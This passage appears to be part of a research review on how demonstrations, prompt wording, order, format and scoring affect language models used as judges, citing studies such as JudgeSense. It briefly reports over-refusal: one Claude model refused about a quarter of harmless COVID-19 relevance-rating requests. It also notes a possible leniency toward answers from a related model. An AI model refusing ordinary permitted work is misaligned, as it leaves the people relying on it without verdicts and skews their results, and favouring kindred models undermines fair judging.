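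Evidence from real language models is mixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large models. But Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires and found that they generally do not. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses the formula above but cautions that a model may not compute a weighted average at all, and may switch abruptly from one hypothesis to another. The formula is a good guide to what an ideal reader could learn from demonstrations, but a much weaker guide to what a particular model will do with them.

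### Copying heads and gradient descent

Other accounts start from the model's internal mechanisms. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers at Anthropic identified some that complete repeated patterns and called them induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more probable now. If "haemoglobin" was followed by "carries" earlier in the text, the head makes "carries" more probable when "haemoglobin" appears again. The causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is clearest in small models built for study and more indirect in large ones.

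Matching exact repetitions would help little in grading, because no two pupils write the same answer, but looser matching might help more. One test prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), written for the Qwen family of real models, has twelve demonstrations made of invented words. Lines such as "kludom trolom blidom" have the label "quil", and lines such as "tratak grodak gridak" have "zorp". The new line, "grinom blorom skedom", shares no whole word with any demonstration, but an attention head that matched the ending "-om" could still fetch "quil". In grading, a head of this kind would fetch the label of a similar answer. This suggests how a model could grade well without representing any standard. It is compatible with the Bayesian account, which describes what the model computes but not how.

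A third account is that in-context learning works like gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, which measures a model's error on some examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. On this account, a transformer achieves the same effect while processing a prompt, without changing its stored weights. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) examine the mathematics behind this proposal and test it on a real model.

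The mathematics is easiest to follow with single numbers. Let the task be to multiply by an unknown number w, and let the prompt contain two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Start from w = 0 with a step size of 0.2. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives:

w = 0 − (0.2 / 2) × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 1

For a new input of 3, the prediction is then 3. A simplified attention layer can reach the same number without ever updating w. It multiplies each example's output by the product of that example's input and the new input, which acts as a measure of similarity, and adds up the results:

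(0.2 / 2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

The right answer is 6. Further layers can act as further steps, and a second step takes w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

A transformer can imitate gradient descent, but Shen and colleagues object that this is little evidence that GPT-3 or LLaMA does. In the supporting experiments, researchers trained transformers on long runs of examples from the same narrow kind of task they later tested, such as fitting straight lines, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built versions would also need more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, so it fails when there are no demonstrations.

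The order of demonstrations affects what real models do, which is a further problem for the comparison with gradient descent. Standard gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than they did under fine-tuning, even with variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. This also counts against the simplest Bayesian account, which multiplies the evidence from each demonstration, as in 0.1 × 3 × 3, and so gives the same result in any order.

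Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The two methods produced clearly different probabilities for the next token. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified only 42% of news stories correctly by topic. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, which is comparable to prompting with a handful. When prompted with so few demonstrations, the model is presumably drawing on knowledge it already has. The researchers could not check every part of the network for a hidden learner, so they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) still lists gradient descent among the things simplified transformers can do, which is a safer claim.

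### Random labels and flipped labels

Experiments that change only the labels test more directly what the demonstrations contribute. In 2022 Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer.

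The result surprised people, but it is consistent with the Bayesian account. Film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" are strong evidence that the task is to judge sentiment, even if half the labels are wrong. The finding does not extend to tasks where the model can learn the standard of judgement only from the labels.

A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead, so that every positive review was labelled "negative", but still scored answers against the true labels. Guessing between two labels scores 50%, so a model that adopts the reversed labels should score well below that, as the large models did. Small models lost only a little accuracy, so they mostly kept using the labels in their usual sense. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, even when every label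 was wrong, so the demonstrations had disrupted their use of the usual meanings but had not got them to adopt the reversed ones.

Pan and colleagues found a matching split in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The ability to recognise a familiar task did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, but the ability to learn a new pairing of inputs and labels improved with both. This largely reconciles the random-label and flipped-label results. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, add that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that models with stronger competition tend to be worse at in-context learning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models still cannot follow flipped labels.

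### Relabelled demonstrations and expert codebooks

The most useful recent correction comes from political science, where trained researchers label texts using a codebook, which works much like a rubric. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used three such datasets: news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Unlike labelling film reviews, labelling these texts requires specialised judgement.

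They first tested whether models follow a codebook's definitions. They moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march", and gave no demonstrations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, kept the original label for 56% of the protest reports and followed the new definition for 11%. For manifestos the figures were 30% and 3%, and most of the remaining answers matched neither. In a smaller test, Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports but for none of the manifesto sentences. The models evidently have strong prior expectations about what label names mean. An institution that uses an ordinary word such as "adequate" in an unusual sense therefore cannot rely on a written definition alone to make a model apply that sense.

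Next they restored the codebooks and added demonstrations, choosing the labelled texts most similar to each new case. The scores below are weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

| | Protests | Violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in use | 5 | 12 | 49 |
| Labelled texts available to choose from | 4,710 | 20,930 | 5,717 |
| Demonstrations in each prompt | 10 | 20 | 8 |
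| Mistral-7B, codebook only | .658 | .548 | .404 |
| Mistral-7B, with demonstrations | .677 | .774 | .551 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook only | .652 | .704 | .485 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with demonstrations | .639 | .806 | .570 |

The labels on these demonstrations mattered a great deal. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on the violence demonstrations but left the codebook correct, Mistral's score dropped from 0.774 to 0.455. In another test, they gave every definition a new label. Against the new definitions, Mistral scored only 0.02 to 0.03, depending on the dataset, when the demonstrations kept their old labels, and 0.49 to 0.70 when they carried the new ones. So models can learn a new pairing of labels and definitions far better from demonstrations than from definitions alone, and the 2022 finding about random labels does not justify labelling demonstrations carelessly.

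Mishra and colleagues also tested a program that returns the most common label among the same retrieved texts, without reading the codebook or using a language model to decide. It achieved about 90% of the improvement that demonstrations had given Mistral on the violence reports, and about 75% on the manifestos. Most of the gain therefore came from looking up the labels of similar cases. The full prompt beat this program in five of six comparisons, but by 0.056 at most. Its advantage was greatest where the similar cases had conflicting labels, which is arguably where judgement is most needed.

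The method uses few-shot prompts but draws on many labelled examples to build them. Three demonstrations raised Mistral's score on the violence reports from 0.548 to 0.744, but the search program picked them from 20,930 labelled reports. When the researchers picked demonstrations at random, scores fell below those of the versions without demonstrations in all 12 comparisons. A teacher with thirty graded answers is between these two cases, since she can look for similar answers among them but may not find any.

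As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, the relabelling tests do not settle whether demonstrations can teach a new boundary between categories, because the categories kept their meanings and only their names changed. Some evidence also suggests that a single label can sway a model for less interesting reasons. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tests five models on three sets of inference questions with one demonstration each. In 11 of the 15 pairings of model and question set, the best result came from a demonstration labelled as an entailment, meaning one text implies the other.

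### Strong models with and without demonstrations

It is no longer safe to assume that a few demonstrations will help a large model, though this was a reasonable assumption in 2020. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a harder set. Their demonstrations contained worked reasoning as well as answers. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

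Demonstrations appeared to help on GSM8K mostly because they taught the models to give answers in the form the standard scoring program expected. The program took the last number in the response as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. When the researchers changed the program to read the box, zero-shot prompts did best. Under the old scoring, even demonstrations with the questions and reasoning blanked out gave some benefit, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained.

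Once the scoring was fixed, the stronger models generally did no better with eight demonstrations than with none, whichever of seven methods was used to select them. Worked solutions from more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, were better than the traditional ones and occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt, as when six Qwen2.5-Max solutions were given to a 72-billion-parameter model on MATH. For that 72-billion-parameter model, replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" often made no difference. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, gained from demonstrations, presumably because the demonstrations supplied steps these models could not produce alone.

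The task-inference account would predict this. An arithmetic problem makes the task clear to a recent model, so demonstrations add no information about what to do. The task may be much less clear when the model is asked to apply a particular examiner's standard. Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to drop demonstrations from mathematics prompts, but a weak reason to drop them from grading prompts.

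Their tests did not include reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, including two reasoning models, to name the winner of a penalty shoot-out from a written commentary. Some of the games had odd rules, such as a point for every miss or victory for the lowest score. The prompt stated the rules, and the task needed only counting. The models averaged 94.6% with no demonstrations and 81.8% with three correctly answered games in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% under every set of rules to between 88% and 98%.

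The comparison is unfair because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that models had found harder without demonstrations, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, since it had already answered the harder questions correctly if all the models saw the same games in the zero-shot test, as the scoring procedure suggests. The researchers do not know why demonstrations lowered performance.

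The same results include exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini improved from 78% to 98% with demonstrations under the rule that the lowest score wins, despite the harder questions. It had a perfect zero-shot score under most of the other rules, so the demonstrations may have corrected a specific misreading.

Demonstrations also modestly improved some models' results in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025). The study tested 28 models against an expert standard on conclusions that hold by default but allow exceptions. One question was whether "Adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence" support the tentative conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. Specialists in this kind of logic accept the inference, though an ordinary reader might well resist it. Asking the models to reason step by step often worsened their results,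 by an average of 11% among those that had scored above 75% without it. When the expert answer is unintuitive, extra reasoning may give a model more chances to revert to the everyday one.

### Demonstrations for LLM judges

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test for judges. It covered 29 judgement tasks, including rating the quality of summaries and translations and the seriousness of medical queries. Three models did each task with no demonstrations and with one human-labelled example per label. With the examples, average agreement with people rose by 0.8% for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.14% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama-3 70B.

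Those averages conceal very large changes in both directions. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched people's, without and then with demonstrations.

| Task | Claude-3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of summaries | 4.5 → 35.6 | 3.3 → 8.9 | 2.6 → 4.6 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 83.6 → 75.0 | 68.8 → 12.0 | 68.8 → 36.6 |
| Coherence of explanations about inference | 84.7 → 83.7 | 39.4 → 86.3 | 73.6 → 77.8 |
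| Type of response to a medical query | 5.6 → 8.6 | 11.0 → 11.6 | 5.6 → 10.2 |

In the medical task, the expert, a nurse, often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", and one example of each label did little to correct the models. The choice of examples may be part of the reason. Van den Burg and colleagues picked cases on which the human evaluators agreed. These tend to be clear cases, which a strict judge and a lenient judge would label alike, so in the terms of the worked example, each such demonstration multiplies the odds by a number close to one. The researchers themselves suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow.

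They had much more success correcting the models' labels afterwards. A simple statistical mapping, fitted on up to 100 human labels per task, converted the models' "non-serious" into the nurse's "not medical" and raised agreement to between 68% and 80%. This shows that much of the disagreement was systematic, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. On the fluency of summaries, the correction raised all three models from below 5% to within a point of 80%. A mapping that gave almost every summary the most common human score could produce the same result, which kappa would reveal but plain accuracy would not.

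Using many more than one example per label may help, as the gain from two to ten demonstrations in the Israeli biology study suggests. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, used up to 128 demonstrations in their main tests. They had GPT-4o rate answers to 200 arithmetic problems on a scale from 1 to 10. In a larger preliminary test without demonstrations, nearly half the ratings changed when GPT-4o rated the same answers again. Its ratings became steadily more consistent as the researchers added demonstrations with written reasons for the rating. Adding more questions and answers without ratings or reasons made almost no difference. Consistency did not improve further at 256 or 512 demonstrations.

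But a model had written the ratings and reasons in those demonstrations, without being given any demonstrations itself. No expert had contributed to them, so they could hardly teach GPT-4o an expert's standard. They could, however, make it consistently apply one of the standards it already varied between. To find out whether the evaluations had also become better, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare them in pairs. It preferred the many-shot ones, even after they corrected for its tendency to favour whichever came first.

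Song and colleagues suggest that consistency may be enough, since perfectly accurate ratings are hard to obtain and earlier work had found that GPT-4 agrees well with people. Consistency is clearly not enough for a specialised standard, because an examiner who gives every answer the same mark is perfectly consistent but doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. The arithmetic problems all had known solutions, so Song and colleagues could have checked whether correct answers got higher ratings than wrong ones. They could also have tested agreement with experts by collecting a few hundred ratings from teachers.

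## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the task fixed

A teacher who writes a prompt for grading biology answers makes several choices that have nothing to do with biology, such as which demonstration comes first, whether a colon or a line break separates an answer from its verdict, and whether to write "grade" or "score". If these choices change the verdicts, the results of a test with a single prompt may depend more on the prompt than on the model. Researchers measure the effect by changing the prompt while keeping the task and the cases the same.

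### Label bias in GPT-3

Early experiments showed that the order of demonstrations could greatly affect accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They put four demonstrations in the prompt and tried every order. Reordering the same four could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first.

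Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. The model favoured labels that were common in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the majority. On a set of texts divided evenly among 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

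These biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, the model gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual 50% cutoff produced many false positives. A cutoff of 68% would have given 94% accuracy, so the model could evidently tell positive reviews from negative ones.

Finding the right cutoff normally requires labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues developed a method called contextual calibration that estimates it without them. The method replaces the new review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion, and records the probability the model gives each label. In their example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by that label's probability for "N/A". The lukewarm review in this table is invented.

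| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probabilities for a lukewarm review | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The verdict changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the calculation amounts to raising the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs with no content, including an empty string.

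Calibration helped most on tasks the model could already do. When the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 sorted news stories by topic with four demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 60.4% with four demonstrations and fell slightly with eight. RTE resembles grading more than news sorting does, and a better cutoff cannot make up for a weak ability to compare texts.

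The method needs no extra labels, so it is compatible with true few-shot learning, but its main assumption fails in grading. "N/A" is neutral as a film review, but a pupil who writes it under the carbon monoxide question deserves to fail. Suppose the model correctly gives that answer a 95% probability of "fail". Calibration would then divide every "fail" probability by 0.95 and every "pass" probability by 0.05, so an answer that the model gave only a 10% probability of "pass" would be marked as a pass. The teacher would need an input exactly on the border between pass and fail, and to write one she would have to know where that border should be.

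### The order and format of demonstrations

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found no order of demonstrations that worked well in general. They tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 100 million to 175 billion parameters. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05).

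Using a larger model solved the problem of order sensitivity on only some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3. A later study, *Order Matters* (2025), similarly reports that order has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

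Under most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often. Calibration raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to pick good orders without using more labelled examples. They had the model invent new examples, discarded the labels it gave them, and kept the orders under which its predictions for these examples were most evenly divided among the labels. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits balanced test sets, but many real tasks are unbalanced. In RAFT's charitable-giving task, about 97% of papers do not belong in the review, so an order that led the model to split them evenly would mislabel many of them.

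Prompt formatting also affects accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Passage" or "Answer". They tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst accuracy on a task was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points over 320 formats.

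The median gap between the best and worst formats is a better guide than the well-known 76-point gap, which came from a single extreme case. Two formats picked at random would usually differ by less than the median. Small differences can still reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points under another format.

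### The dispute over scoring methods

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They objected to two common scoring methods. One compares the probabilities of the permitted answers and ignores what the model would write. The other searches the model's response for an answer in a fixed form, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing.

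Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with an LLM judge that was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response. Under the earlier methods, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, results were stable under both methods.

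Hua and colleagues' results are strong evidence that poor scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity on benchmarks. They fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that demonstrations seemed to help with arithmetic mainly because of how a program extracted the answers, and Zhao and colleagues' finding that a better cutoff could make an apparently bad prompt perform well. Sclar and colleagues used both of the scoring methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their results do not show how much of Sclar and colleagues' 76-point difference came from scoring.

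Stable average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the response was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the average barely moved. A stable average is enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but it would be unfair to a pupil if the same answer passed under one prompt and failed under another.

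A further difficulty with using an LLM judge to settle the matter is that the judge also works from a prompt. Hua and colleagues partly checked this. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly identical results as judges, and people's decisions closely matched the judge's. But the judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. When the task itself is to grade an answer, no such reference may exist, and the model's verdict is the result. A more flexible scorer could not reconcile "pass" with "fail", because they are different answers rather than two phrasings of the same one. A shift in the cutoff also matters more here than in a sentiment test, because much of an examiner's standard is where they set the boundary between a pass and a fail.

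### Separating wording from randomness

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) is a benchmark that tests language models used as judges. It first appeared in April 2026, and Bellibatlu has since rebuilt it. The current version has 880 items across four tasks, and each of 25 judges gives a verdict on every item under two wordings of the same request. For example, one coherence prompt begins "How coherent is the following text?", while another asks the judge to assign a coherence rating. Both ask for a number from 1 to 5.

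A judge may change its verdict even when the wording stays the same, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Bellibatlu therefore also gave each judge an identical prompt twice, measured the agreement between the two verdicts, and subtracted it from the agreement across wordings.

Suppose two judges each grade 100 answers under two wordings of a prompt, and each gives the same verdict both times on 85. When they grade the answers twice under the same wording, the first judge repeats its verdict on 98 answers and the second on 86. Rewording therefore lowers the first judge's agreement by 13 percentage points and the second's by only one. Both judges changed 15 verdicts when the prompt was reworded, but nearly all of the second judge's changes would probably have happened without the rewording.

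A judge can be unreliable even when rewording the prompt has little effect. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same coherence rating to 62.8% of texts when the prompt was reworded and to 63.0% when it was repeated unchanged. Rewording lowered agreement by only 0.2 points, but the model changed more than a third of its ratings when the prompt stayed the same. Bellibatlu therefore excludes from the pooled results any judge whose self-agreement on repeated prompts is below 90% for a task.

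Randomness can also hide a judge's dependence on wording. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose that at an ordinary temperature, a model passes a borderline answer 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. Two verdicts under the same wording then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Rewording seems to lower agreement by only four percentage points. At temperature zero, the same model always gives its likelier verdict, so it passes the answer every time under the first wording and fails it every time under the second. Rewording then lowers agreement on that answer from 100% to zero.

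In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real judges. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from one to zero, the chance that two identical requests would get different verdicts fell from 35% to under 1%, but their measure of how much the verdicts depended on the prompt rose nearly fivefold. A teacher who gets the same grade twice at temperature zero has therefore learned little about whether another wording would give the same grade.

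Randomness can also make a judge look more sensitive to wording than it is if researchers make only a few calls per prompt and do not correct for chance differences. Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to the prompt than Google's Gemma-3 until Feng and colleagues made that correction, after which it seemed less sensitive.

### Results from JudgeSense

Bellibatlu ran all but one of the judges at temperature zero. The table shows how much agreement the judges lost on average when the wording changed, after subtracting the disagreement that occurs without any change.

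| Task | Permitted answers | Judges counted | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a text | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is factually correct | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

All four losses are statistically distinguishable from zero. Bellibatlu set two points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice, but only after seeing the first judge's results. Seven of the 25 judges come from one developer, Alibaba, and related models tend to have similar weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness are clearly larger than two points.

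The coherence results also answer part of the objection about rigid scoring. Llama-3.1-8B changed its rating for 33.2% of texts when the wording of the prompt changed. Randomness can't explain this, because the model gave the same rating every time an identical prompt was repeated. Nor can a failure to recognise its answers, because it always returned a readable rating.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are less stable partly because there are more ways for them to change. When Bellibatlu merged 4 and 5 into "high" and 1 to 3 into "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changes were of one point. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises one-point changes only lightly, but they matter a great deal when they cross a pass mark.

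Asking only for a pass or a fail would probably make the verdict change less often, but the model's underlying judgement might be no steadier. If a new wording lowers the model's probability of "pass" from 90% to 55%, the verdict at temperature zero is still "pass". The same shift could easily move a rating from 5 to 4. The smaller losses on the two-answer tasks may therefore reflect the answer format as well as better judgement.

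The judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best one matched the human rating 45.2% of the time, while always answering "4" would have matched it 34.8% of the time. The human rating was a rounded average of three people's scores, so some texts probably had no clearly correct rating.

The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of task. Among the judges that reliably repeated their own judgements, the loss on coherence ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Size was a poor guide to stability, as the largest of three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) was not consistently the most stable.

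In the relevance task, where the passages were about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them. Some topics are more likely to trigger a refusal than others, so a school or hospital that dropped the missing verdicts would lose cases unevenly.

### Errors in the first version

This kind of test can go wrong when a change in wording reverses what an answer means, as happened in the first version of JudgeSense. It reported that each of its nine judges changed its verdict on factual questions for about 37% of the prompt pairs. But one of the five wordings asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, while under the other four "yes" meant accurate. A judge that answered correctly under both kinds of wording therefore appeared to contradict itself.

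Five wordings form ten pairs, four of which include the reversed wording. That share, 40%, is close to the 37% of pairs on which the judges' verdicts seemed to change. The rate was nearly identical for every judge, which suggested that the test was at fault. GPT-4o-mini had checked whether the two prompts in each pair were equivalent and approved 494 of the 500 pairs, so it must have missed most of the reversals.

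The tasks that compared two texts had a different fault. The correct choice always came first, so a judge that answered "A" without reading anything was perfectly consistent, just like a judge that always chose correctly. The current version presents each pair in both orders. Bellibatlu also withdrew an earlier version's conclusion that the task matters more than the judge, because it rested on three Anthropic models that behaved much alike.

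The rebuilt benchmark still assumes that the two wordings in each pair mean the same thing. No independent reader confirmed this, although Bellibatlu published all the wordings for inspection. The tests are entirely in English and include no OpenAI models.

### Detailed prompts, rating scales and models

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared prompts with three levels of guidance on ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The shortest prompt had only a basic instruction. The middle one had fuller instructions and a few demonstrations, and the longest added detailed criteria, a procedure and more demonstrations.

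In the first part of the study, the models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. People recruited online had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7. The researchers combined each model and prompt with four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100), then converted all the ratings to the 1-to-7 scale. The average rating from a given combination differed from the human average by 0.11 points.

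That figure overstates the judges' accuracy on individual sentences, because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.49 points (0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity), which is still modest on a seven-point scale.

On the −3 to 3 scale, the models rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, possibly because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. The largest shift in a judge's average from changing the scale alone was 0.93 points. Longer prompts reduced this problem and lowered the typical error on toxicity from 0.68 to 0.50 points, but they made almost no difference to sentiment, where the models were already accurate.

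In the second part, the models checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions on many subjects. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the correct solution, and decided whether the answer was right. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%. An error was lenient if the judge accepted a wrong answer. The table gives results for 12,000 verdicts with each type of prompt, and the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

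| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Lenient share of errors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with demonstrations | 96.8% | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with demonstrations | 96.0% | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but it made them stricter. They accepted 81 fewer wrong answers than with the basic prompt and rejected 150 more correct ones. A school might prefer the long prompt if it mainly wants to keep wrong answers from passing, or the basic prompt if it is more worried about failing correct ones.

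However, besides adding detail, the long prompt set a stricter standard by requiring sound reasoning as well as the right final answer. A judge that rejected a correct result because of a serious mistake in the working was following its instructions. The change in leniency is therefore partly a sign that the models obeyed the prompt, as a teacher would want.

The reference labels are another limitation, because most of them came from the judges being tested. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct. They settled the other 47 cases by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so every judge was automatically scored as correct on those, and the study could not detect any mistake they all shared.

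The long prompt increased errors only on cases where the judges' own vote had set the label. Among the 124 cases with near-unanimous agreement, errors rose from 47 under the basic prompt to 159 under the long one. Among the 47 cases settled by hand, errors fell from 359 to 316. The long prompt may therefore have helped the judges on the hardest cases, although their accuracy there averaged only 64.4% across all prompts.

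The choice of model made the biggest difference in answer checking. On the 47 hardest cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 33.7% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right 81.4%. Lenient mistakes made up 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors but 41.1% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini's leniency may reflect a preference for answers from a related model.

For the rating tasks, whether scores were too high or too low depended largely on the model, but no model was best throughout. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, ranked first on toxicity with four combinations of prompt and scale but ninth out of ten with two others. A test with one prompt and one scale could therefore be misleading about which model is the best judge.

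### Borderline cases and expert standards

These results carry over only partly to specialised judgement. Sentiment and toxicity depend on common usage, and members of the public supplied the human ratings. The answer checkers were given the correct solution, which made their task much easier than deciding how complete a pupil's explanation must be. An accuracy of 96.5% under those conditions is weak evidence of how well the same models would apply an examiner's standard.

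Changes to the setup affected the judges more on difficult cases than on easy ones. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and changing one part of the setup moved a judge's average rating by more than 0.2 points in 28% of comparisons for toxicity, but only 3% for sentiment. In answer checking, changing the amount of detail in the prompt altered 2.5% of all verdicts and 17.5% of those on the 47 hardest cases. Changing the model altered 4.1% of all verdicts and 36.5% of those on the hardest cases.

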